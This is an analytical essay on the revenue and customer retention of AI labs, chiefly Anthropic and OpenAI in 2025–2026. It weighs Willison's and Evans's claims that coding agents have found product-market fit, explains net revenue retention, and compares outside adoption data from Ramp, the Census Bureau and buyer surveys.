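Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023 and earned $41 million that year, then $386 million in 2024, according to Rijo. Much of its early revenue came from other software companies that built products on its models. In August 2025 two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's run rate of about $4 billion, according to unnamed sources in a VentureBeat story that Willison cites. These customers were in effect reselling Claude to programmers and could switch to another model or build their own.

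Claude Code let Anthropic sell to those programmers directly. The company opened it to the general public in May 2025, and Claude Code's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion within six months, according to Futurum Group. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the figure at more than $2.5 billion, over twice what it had been at the start of the year.

Anthropic's total run rate that month was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up only about 18% of it. Coding's total share was larger, because Cursor, Copilot and companies with their own tools were also buying tokens to write software. Still, Anthropic was already a large business without Claude Code, its best-known agent. The run rate more than tripled between February and May. A breakdown by product would show how much of that growth came from Claude Code, but the published figures don't include one.

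Anthropic has since tried to sell agents to people who don't write code. Its Cowork product applies Claude Code's approach to office tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or reviewing a contract. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude chat. Anthropic also lets developers run their agents on its systems for $0.08 per hour of active session time, plus the usual token charges.

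A lab that sells finished products can lose some of its API sales. After Anthropic released a version of Claude for lawyers, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from consumption and $6.9 billion, or 21%, from subscriptions. Consumption includes a start-up's API calls, a bank's purchases of Claude through Amazon, and an engineer's use of Claude Code when the employer pays by the token. Because the figure combines all of these, it can't show how far the company has moved from supplying other software makers to selling its own agents.

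### Willison's case for product-market fit

Willison argued on 27 May 2026 that both labs had found product-market fit with coding agents, including versions for general office work. He thought GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were the first models to make such agents reliably useful. His evidence that these agents had become a business came mostly from prices.

He was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each for personal plans. He used a program that counts tokens to work out that his last 30 days of use would have cost $1,199.79 at Anthropic's API prices and $980.37 at OpenAI's, so he had received about $2,180 of tokens for $200. He described himself as only a moderately heavy user. He had assumed large companies got similar discounts, but found that they did not.

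In August 2025 Anthropic told Enterprise customers that a seat included enough usage for a typical working day. It later cut the price of a seat to $20 a month and began charging API prices for all usage. A company spokesperson said the change was made in November 2025, but existing customers learned of it only as they renewed their contracts. OpenAI moved Codex to token-based pricing on 2 April 2026 for most plans and on 23 April for existing Enterprise customers.

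API prices also rose that month. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 after Willison adjusted for a change in how the model divides text into tokens. Enterprise customers tend to sign for a year, so the labs had moved their best customers from a deep discount to the full price just as that price rose. Willison therefore called April 2026 the point when useful agents began to produce serious revenue.

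Willison also explained why consumer subscriptions would not be enough. At $10 to $20 a month, a lab would need one to two billion subscribers for four years to pay for $1 trillion of infrastructure. At $200 a month, which he thought companies would readily pay for each user, raising the same sum over four years would take about 104 million users.

He then looked at hiring, and classed 229 of OpenAI's 703 open jobs (32.6%) and 105 of Anthropic's 390 (26.9%) as enterprise sales and support. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. It had linked the deal to higher usage limits for customers, which suggested to him that it needed the capacity for inference.

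Stories of companies shocked by their bills, including Uber, which overspent its AI budget, did not change his mind. The best pricing advice he had heard was that a customer should suck air through their teeth and then say yes.

The pricing argument is the strongest part, because if customers keep buying after they lose a discount, they value the product at closer to its full price. But in May many of them had not yet reached a renewal, so he was partly predicting what they would do. The job listings are weaker evidence, since a company can hire salespeople in the hope that demand will follow.

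The $2,180 figure is what Willison's tokens would have sold for, and they cost the labs much less to produce. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, his $1,200 of Claude tokens would have cost around $180 to serve, and probably less, because many customers pay below the list price. Anthropic may have lost money on his $100 plan, but far less than the $1,100 a month that list prices would suggest.

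### Evans's narrower claim

Around the same time, Evans (2026) made the narrower claim that agentic coding "really has product-market fit". He called it the first big general use of the technology but did not extend the claim to other office work. He wrote that technology companies were together paying Anthropic $3 billion to $4 billion a month. He thought inference on its own was already clearly making money, but that the labs were very far from working out their pricing and margins.

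Evans expected the shortage of computing capacity to ease as new data centres opened and models became more efficient. He also expected there to be too many competitors for any of them to keep prices high. He compared the market to mobile data, where traffic has grown more than 1,500-fold in 15 years and operators take in about a trillion dollars a year. But the operators' shares have been flat for decades, because other companies built the valuable services that run on the networks. A lab could likewise sell something that everybody needs and still keep little of the value.

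His account leaves out ChatGPT. He wrote that coding alone was driving the surge in demand, but also that the two labs had a combined run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2025, when, in his view, agentic coding did not yet work. Anthropic accounted for about $9 billion of that. Most of the remaining $21 billion presumably came from ChatGPT, whose subscribers were paying for something other than a coding agent.

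### What the accounts show

Willison expected the S-1 filings to show how real the change was. Only Anthropic has filed one, and its figures support him on the size of the change. Its second-quarter revenue exceeded the forecast he had quoted. He had also repeated a rumour that Anthropic might make its first profit that quarter, and Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million.

The filing fits his choice of April less well. Subtracting Sacra's figure for the first nine months of 2025 from the year's total leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter, and Anthropic's growth from one quarter to the next then looks like this:

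| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Growth jumped in the first quarter, before either lab changed its prices in April. This timing suggests the cause dates from November 2025, when the better models came out and, according to the spokesperson, Anthropic changed its Enterprise prices. Because both happened in the same month, the accounts don't show how much of the growth came from a more useful product and how much from a higher price.

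OpenAI's revenue grew by less than 20% in the second quarter, the first under the new Codex prices, so April was not a turning point for the company. Business sales doubled in the third quarter, after OpenAI released newer models and cut prices, but total revenue then stopped growing in the autumn. Willison was right about where OpenAI's growth would come from, but that growth had not yet begun in May.

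The best evidence on office work outside programming comes from the S-1. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who does not write code. That is several times what a typical consumer pays, so employers see some value in the product, but it is well below the $200 in Willison's calculation. At $75 a month, a lab would need about 280 million such users to pay for his $1 trillion of infrastructure in four years. The average may hide a few heavy users among many who rarely open the program, and usage could grow as agents improve. For now, customers spend less on agents for general office work than on coding agents.

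Evans was right that pricing was unsettled. Both labs have cut token prices since he wrote, and Anthropic estimates that its cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A Morningstar analyst expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions as more customers pay by use.

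On balance, Evans's version has held up better. Coding agents had found a market by early 2026, and Anthropic was the first to profit from it. There is still little evidence of a similar market in other office work, and OpenAI's business sales have had only one very strong quarter. But both writers gave too little weight to ChatGPT's subscribers, who doubled in number between February and the autumn and pay more in one quarter than Anthropic earned in all of 2025.

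### Google and the listed Chinese developers

Google's models are much harder to assess this way. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, where a better model may bring in more advertising or keep a customer subscribed without a separate sale. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, but that figure doesn't separate paying users from the rest. OpenAI counts weekly users, and a monthly count for the same product is always at least as large as a weekly one.

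Google's cloud revenue doesn't reliably measure demand for Gemini either, because it includes sales of Claude and payments from Anthropic for computing capacity. Anthropic has hosting commitments of at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. Some of Google's AI income therefore depends on how well a competitor's product sells.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, publish accounts that separate their main lines of business. When they listed, most of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, while most of MiniMax's came from consumer apps such as Talkie, a companion chatbot, and Hailuo, a video generator. The same growth rate would mean different things at the two companies, because Zhipu has to keep winning installation contracts while MiniMax has to keep individual users paying for entertainment.

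## Testing whether customers stay and spend more

A lab's sales can grow quickly even while many customers leave, as long as new ones arrive faster. To see whether customers stay and spend more, analysts follow a fixed group of them over time. The usual measure for business customers is net revenue retention. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier had, as a group, increased their spending about ninefold.

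### Net revenue retention

The formula compares one group of customers at two dates:

net revenue retention = what customers from a year ago pay now ÷ what the same customers paid then

Suppose a lab had three customers in September 2025:

| Customer | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $100,000 | $330,000 |
| Software company | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Retailer | $40,000 | left |
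| Total | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Net revenue retention is 400,000 / 200,000, or 200%. A hospital that signed up in January 2026 would not count, however much it spent. The retailer's departure is hard to see in the result because the bank's extra spending more than makes up for it.

Gross revenue retention leaves out any increase in a customer's spending, so it shows losses more clearly. Here the bank counts for $100,000, the software company for $60,000 and the retailer for nothing, which gives 80%. The median for companies that sell software to businesses was 91% in 2025, according to a SaaS Capital survey quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026). The invented lab has doubled its sales to existing customers, but it is losing revenue to departures and cutbacks faster than a typical software company.

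Anthropic's 900% could hide lost customers in the same way. If customers who provided a fifth of the earlier revenue had left, the rest would have needed to spend about eleven times as much as before to reach that figure.

The 900% figure is still strong evidence that existing customers wanted more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If the 900% covers all customers and compares the same two quarters, customers from a year earlier provided about $12.4 billion of the quarter's $17.0 billion, and those who joined during the year provided about $4.5 billion. This split is rough because companies choose different periods and sometimes leave out small accounts, but most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers.

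Analysts had not expected this. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% and set an upper bound of 170% until the S-1 came out. At 170%, customers from a year earlier would have provided only $2.3 billion of third-quarter revenue. PitchBook's range would have been good for a seller of ordinary software, whose customers mostly expand by buying more seats. But an AI customer that moves from a chatbot to agents can multiply its token use without hiring anyone.

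Some of the ninefold increase came from the new Enterprise pricing, which could raise a customer's bill for the same work. The starting point was also low, since many companies were only trying Claude Code in September 2025. A firm that gave it to 20 engineers that month and to 400 a year later could easily have increased its spending twentyfold, but it can't repeat that increase with the same 400 engineers.

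### Why the figure reacts slowly

Net revenue retention looks back a full year, so it stays high for months after growth slows. Suppose Anthropic's revenue had stopped growing completely in September 2026 and stayed at $16.96 billion a quarter. Total revenue would still compare well with the year before:

| Quarter | Revenue a year earlier | Revenue with no further growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
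| Fourth, 2026 | $2.04 billion | $16.96 billion | 831% |
| First, 2027 | $4.73 billion | $16.96 billion | 358% |
| Second, 2027 | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | 147% |
| Third, 2027 | $16.96 billion | $16.96 billion | 100% |

Net revenue retention leaves out new customers, so it would be somewhat lower in each row, but it would fall at a similar pace. A version that compared twelve-month totals would fall more slowly.

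Anthropic's net revenue retention of 900% will almost certainly fall. If the company's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% per quarter, it would multiply by 4.7 in a year. Some of that revenue would come from new customers, so net revenue retention would be below 470%, which would still be extraordinary for a company of this size.

The 900% figure also doesn't show what customers do after a year of heavy use, because hardly any have reached that point. About three-quarters of the revenue Anthropic has recognised since it began commercial sales in 2023 came in the six months to September 2026, so the figure compares heavy use with light use. After a year of large bills, a customer may have found more work for its agents or learned which ones were wasting money. It will first be possible to compare two periods of heavy use in the second quarter of 2027.

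### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the same quarter for which it reported 900% retention. Much of that fall is due to a larger starting figure, since revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. The company added $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If it had added $6.8 billion again, growth would still have dropped to 59%. Revenue fell about $1.4 billion short of that level, and much further short of what it would have been if it had kept more than doubling every quarter.

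Price cuts are the easiest explanation to quantify. Anthropic says that they and contract discounts cost it roughly $600 million, and adding that back would raise growth to 52%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some customers presumably used more tokens because they were cheaper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to lower its own prices, in which case this explanation overlaps with competition from rival models.

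Mowshowitz puts more weight on the models themselves. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the same quarter, which fits this account. Some of that increase may have come from companies that would otherwise have spent more on Claude. However, OpenAI was also cutting prices, and no published data track customers from one lab to the other.

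Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter. That is plausible for customers who pay by the token, because engineers on holiday start fewer tasks. But OpenAI's growth sped up over the same months, from less than 20% to nearly 50%, so any summer lull across the market must have been mild. Anthropic's sales have been large for too short a time to show a seasonal pattern.

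The last explanation concerns data-retention terms, the rules on how long a supplier keeps what customers send it. Mowshowitz points to a passage in the S-1 about data-retention issues with Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model. A bank or hospital with strict privacy rules might have to avoid a model with those terms. He does not estimate the lost sales, and the problem would affect only one part of the product range.

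Rival models and lower prices are the best-supported causes. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Anthropic is more cautious about the longer run, writing in a filing quoted by Kahn, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

### Dependence on a few large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and about 21% in the third quarter, according to Sacra. None provided more than 10% over the nine months. In August 2025, two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, provided about 30% of the company's run rate.

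The falling share means that the company has become less dependent on its largest customers. The two percentages also suggest that the slowdown came from those customers. They imply that the top five provided about 29% of revenue in the first half of the year. If their share was the same in both quarters, they spent about $3.4 billion in the second quarter and $3.6 billion in the third, an increase of only about 6%, while everyone else's spending rose by more than 60%, and by slightly more in dollars than it had in the second quarter.

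On this estimate, the five largest customers account for the whole $1.4 billion shortfall. The published percentages are rounded, and the top five may not have been the same companies throughout, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, very large customers are the most able to negotiate discounts and to test a rival's model on their own work, which fits the two best-supported explanations.

The rest of Anthropic's revenue is spread widely but unevenly. Over the twelve months to September 2026 it divides as follows:

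| Customers' spending over twelve months | Number of customers | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | about $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | about $230 |

The first average is misleading because the top five customers spent about $8.3 billion in nine months, nearly a third of the $26.1 billion. Without them, the average falls below $1.5 million. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. Losing a typical top-five customer would cost Anthropic about 4% of its quarterly revenue, which would be painful but survivable. A change by all five at once would matter much more.

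Anthropic may also lose some customers by enforcing its usage policy and commercial terms more strictly. According to Sacra, the company estimates that customers who broke those rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Losing them would reduce retention regardless of how much they liked the product.

### What customers have promised to spend

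Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognised. If a customer signs a three-year contract with a minimum of $12 million a year, the lab's obligations rise by $36 million on the first day, and $24 million of that remains after a year. A customer with no spending commitment adds nothing to the total, even if it spent $50 million last year.

Anthropic had $13.8 billion of these obligations at the end of September 2026, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's pace of sales. The contracts run for different lengths of time, so the part due in the next quarter must be smaller than the total. US accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less, and if Anthropic does so, customers have promised somewhat more than $13.8 billion.

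Obligations grew by 28% in the third quarter while revenue grew by 47%, so obligations fell from 93% of quarterly revenue in June to 81% in September. Most of Anthropic's future revenue therefore depends on customers choosing to keep using its models, although its own commitments to buy compute run for many years.

Many customers can leave at short notice, so Anthropic has increasingly tried to move businesses into non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending, Kahn reports.

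When a lab offers a discount in return for a minimum payment, it gives up some income in good years for protection in bad ones. For example, a customer that uses $12 million of tokens a year at list price might sign a contract with a 20% discount and a $9 million minimum. If its use stays the same, it pays $9.6 million, and the lab gives up $2.4 million. If its use halves, it pays $9 million instead of the $6 million it would have owed without a contract.

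These contracts also make retention figures harder to interpret. In the second case, the customer's use has fallen by half, but revenue from the customer has fallen by only 25% from the original $12 million, and the rest of the decline may not appear until the contract ends. As minimum spending commitments become more common, analysts will need token volumes as well as revenue to see whether customers are still finding uses for the models.

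### How long consumers keep subscribing

Consumers rarely sign long contracts, so their cohort curves show departures sooner. The best current data come from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which tracks subscribers to four AI providers using 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers. The records run from January 2021 to April 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*).

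The abstract gives a range of 20% to 45% for annual retention. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), lists the providers separately:

| Provider | Subscribers still paying after a year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 45% |
| xAI | about 33% |
| Anthropic | about 30% |
| Google | about 25% |
| Netflix and Spotify | nearly 70% each |

OpenAI loses new subscribers fastest in the first month, after which only 77% were still paying. Of those, about 58% were still subscribed at the end of the year, an average loss of a little under 5% a month. Netflix and Spotify lose about 3% a month averaged over the whole first year, so much of the gap between ChatGPT and the streaming services comes from people who pay once and leave. Two retention figures aren't enough to tell whether ChatGPT's retention had levelled off by the twelfth month.

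At this rate of loss, OpenAI constantly needs new subscribers. If its roughly 78 million subscribers in June 2026 left at the American rate of about 5% a month, OpenAI lost nearly 11 million of them over the summer and needed at least 33 million sign-ups to grow by 22 million that quarter. It has managed this so far, but growth that depends on so many sign-ups could stop quickly if fewer people were curious to try the product.

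The figure for Claude is less informative about current subscribers. Only people who had subscribed by April 2025, before Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public, could have a twelve-month record by April 2026. Faisal reports that the share of consumers paying for Claude tripled between January and April 2026. This means at least two-thirds of April's subscribers had joined or returned since January, so the 30% is a poor guide to how long they will stay.

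Card data can also overstate losses. Someone who cancels a personal plan because their employer bought them a seat looks like a lost customer, though the lab may now earn more from them. A person who moves from ChatGPT to Claude is a real loss to OpenAI but still pays for AI. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases.

Forgetfulness can make subscribers look more loyal than they are. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, estimated that obstacles to cancelling, such as inattention, roughly double what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers. A flat stretch in a cohort curve may therefore partly reflect people who haven't noticed the monthly charge. Usage-based revenue has less of this problem, because a customer who forgets about an API account usually sends no requests and pays nothing. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this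 way, so it is less exposed than a company that relies on subscriptions.

### Which developers stay with a model

Developers on OpenRouter can switch models more easily than almost anyone, because one account works for every model there. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They followed monthly cohorts of each model's new users and resumed counting anyone who returned after a month away.

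Most groups of users shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. In the early Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet groups, for example, about 40% of users were still active after five months. Among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, only those who arrived in its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers, and every later group left at about the same fast rate. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, apparently after trying alternatives.

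Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the lasting groups to what they call the glass slipper effect. Some developers have a task that no existing model can do well. They adopt the first model that succeeds and build their software around it, so switching to a slightly better one later is not worth the trouble. Later arrivals have no such unsolved task, so they switch more readily.

The study can't confirm this directly because it was done without access to the text of requests, which would show what the loyal users were doing. People who adopt a model in its first month may simply be more serious users who would stay longer with any model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which uses account-level OpenRouter data up to April 2026, provides some support for that. Among people trying a new model, 6.9% of experienced users were still active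 on it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4% of the others. But having more serious users can't alone explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick kept none of their early groups, so a model's quality at launch probably matters too.

Borri and colleagues also measured whether users stayed with a provider, which is closer to what a lab's income depends on. Across five providers, between 41% and 58% of new accounts came back at least once within twelve weeks. In the twelfth week itself, 12.8% of Anthropic's new accounts were active, the highest share of the five, compared with 6.4% of Meta's. These shares are far lower than 40% after five months, but they cover every new account over two years, including those that sent a single request, and count only accounts active in that particular week.

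Both studies probably understate loyalty among the customers who matter most to the labs. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and seven in ten of its accounts use at least two providers. Large companies tend to buy directly or through a cloud provider. A developer who leaves OpenRouter to sign a contract with Anthropic counts as a departure.

Spending on OpenRouter moves between models much faster than between the companies that make them. Near the end of the period Borri and colleagues studied, only 35% of the top ten models by spending were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers.

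## Checking adoption with data from outside the labs

Labs choose which of their figures to publish, how to define them and when to release them. Outside data is a check on those choices, and for most of 2026 analysts had little else. Kitson (2026) explained in August, in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, that analysts relied on records of customers' spending because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was disclosing financial figures. Anthropic's filing has reduced the need for outside data, but OpenAI still publishes no accounts, and Anthropic's don't show how many of its customers also pay a competitor.

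Most outside sources measure adoption, the share of businesses or people who use or pay for AI. Their estimates for businesses range from about a quarter to more than two-thirds, depending on who is sampled and what counts as adoption.

### Payment records

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on what more than 85,000 American businesses buy through its products. Ramp identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the line items on receipts and bills. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product, whether it spends $20 or $2 million.

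*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI in October 2026. Of all the businesses, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both labs. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers in the sample and 70% of OpenAI's, so a gain for one lab need not be a loss for the other.

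Firms that choose Ramp may be keener on new technology than most. Ramp has called this a fair criticism, but argues that its index may still be too low because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional bank of the US central banking system, gives Google's Gemini as an example of a free tool the index misses. The article describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure applies only to Ramp's customers. Ramp also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as partners for its data business, so it is not fully independent of the companies it measures.

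Small monthly changes in the index mean very little. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that Anthropic's share rose by 0.34 percentage points in August to 43.8%, but Ramp later lowered the August figure to 43.5%, which removed nearly the whole increase. Longer comparisons are also unreliable, because Ramp has enlarged its sample and changed how it tracks sellers, as *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. Ramp originally put OpenAI's April share at 32.3%, and its later releases imply 39.6% for May. Most of that jump must come from the changes in method, because OpenAI's share was otherwise flat that month.

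### The Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of businesses. It sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, but not which lab's model it used or how much it paid.

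Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 25.0% of employers in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026 said they had used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Larger firms use AI more. Willison averaged the six latest surveys available to him and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

The wording of the question can have a large effect on measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which a firm could easily take to exclude marketing or accounting. It then asked about any business function, and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the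 question, and measured adoption barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the Bureau's low numbers to its old survey question. The first rewording showed that Ramp was partly right, but the Bureau's rate is still less than half of Ramp's. The two sources also disagree within industries, so even if Ramp has more software and finance companies among its customers, that isn't the main reason for the gap. The Census figures come from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

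| Share of businesses using or paying for AI | Ramp, September 2026 | Census Bureau, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 55.9% | 19.8% |
| Information, including software | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% | about 14% |

The Census rate for all industries rose about five points between May and October, so the difference in dates explains only a little of the gap. Either Ramp's customers are unusual within every industry, or many firms use AI without reporting it.

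There is some evidence for underreporting. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed noted that in Europe about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying the European pattern to the United States, they estimated that 34% of firms use AI, twice what the Bureau found with its new question. They suggest the difference arises partly because the European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition, while the American one has a single general question. The true rate for American businesses is therefore probably above 25%, but Ramp's 57% is too high for the whole country unless the Bureau is missing more than half of all users.

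Surveys of individuals find higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports an adoption rate of 18% among firms, while 41% of individuals said in late 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right because a company with 10,000 employees counts once in the first and up to 10,000 times in the second.

Adoption can also be very light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

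### Surveys of buyers

Menlo Ventures, a venture firm, asks the people who choose AI models for large companies how they divide their budgets. In a December 2025 report based on responses from about 500 American decision-makers, the firm estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It estimated Anthropic's share in coding at 54%.

Buyers can describe purchases missing from Ramp's data, such as a bank's contract with a cloud company. But they estimate from memory, and a few hundred people may not represent the few customers who spend the most. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic and benefits if others think Anthropic is winning. Other reports can repeat its numbers without disclosing that interest. PitchBook gives the same 54% share of enterprise coding in its case for Anthropic's quality, and an analyst who finds the figure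 in both places should not count it twice.

### App and web traffic

Companies such as Similarweb and Sensor Tower estimate how many people visit a website or open an app. They typically collect usage data from a sample of browsers and phones, then scale the results up to a whole population. This works reasonably well for consumer chatbots, but it misses API requests and doesn't distinguish free users from subscribers.

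Forecasts of user numbers have the same limits. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. ChatGPT would have nearly seven times as many American users as Claude, yet Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI.

### What people use the models for

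Only the labs can see what their users type, so the most detailed studies of use depend on the labs' own data. These studies are less independent than payment records, because the lab decides which accounts to include and whether to publish.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, covers messages from OpenAI's consumer plans. The team, which included OpenAI staff and outside economists, used a model to sort the messages so that no researcher had to read them. Work's share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later because private use grew much faster than work use. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Writing was the most common kind of work, and programming made up only 4.2% of all messages.

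The study leaves out business accounts and the API, so it can't show how companies use OpenAI's models. It also predates the rise in OpenAI's sales of coding agents. But it shows that ChatGPT had a large consumer market that depended little on coding.

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index. In the March 2026 edition, just under half of Claude chat conversations were for work, 42% were personal and 12% were for coursework. The September 2025 edition also examined API traffic and found that in 77% of cases the customer handed over a whole task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half in chat. Each conversation counts once, however many tokens it uses, so the chat results are weak evidence of where Anthropic's revenue comes from.

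Ramp's new figures by department are more useful for that. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, according to Kharazian. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This is the first sign in payment data of substantial demand outside programming. However, Kharazian expects support chatbots to run on cheaper models, which would bring the labs less money per task.

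### Companies, dollars and tokens

The latest business figures all put Anthropic ahead, but by very different margins.

| Businesses on Ramp | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share paying the lab, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of spending on tokens, week to 23 October | 60.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of tokens used, week to 23 October | 59.8% | 37.2% |

The first row counts every business equally, although their spending is extremely uneven. In October the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of about $10,200 per employee. A company with 50 employees would spend $816 a month at the first rate and $510,000 at the second. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue from companies, so a lab could lose most of its small customers with little effect on this revenue, but could lose most of it if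 its largest customers left.

Prices separate dollars from tokens. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4% of the money they spent on the lab's models. Three invented labs show how each measure can have its own leader:

| Lab | Customers | Total spending | Price per million tokens | Tokens used |
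|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | $60,000 | $0.50 | 120 billion |
| B | 30 | **$120,000** | $2.00 | 60 billion |
| C | 10 | $80,000 | $0.20 | **400 billion** |

Lab A has the widest reach, B earns the most and C does the most work for its customers. Among the real labs, too, different measures put different labs ahead around the end of 2025. Anthropic was well ahead in spending in Menlo's survey, but more businesses on Ramp were still paying OpenAI. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in its share of businesses on Ramp in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

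Token use and spending can also move in opposite directions. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, total token use in Ramp's sample rose by 37.1% and spending by 8.9%. Based on those totals and OpenAI's share of each, businesses used about 27% more OpenAI tokens but paid OpenAI about 14% less in total, because the average price per token fell.

Those weekly numbers should be read with caution because they come only from businesses that connect their AI accounts to one of Ramp's products, which Ramp describes as slightly more technical than its usual sample. They also imply that spending on Anthropic rose by 28% in four weeks, whereas Kharazian gives growth of 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI for all of October. A few very large accounts may be enough to swing a single week's figures.

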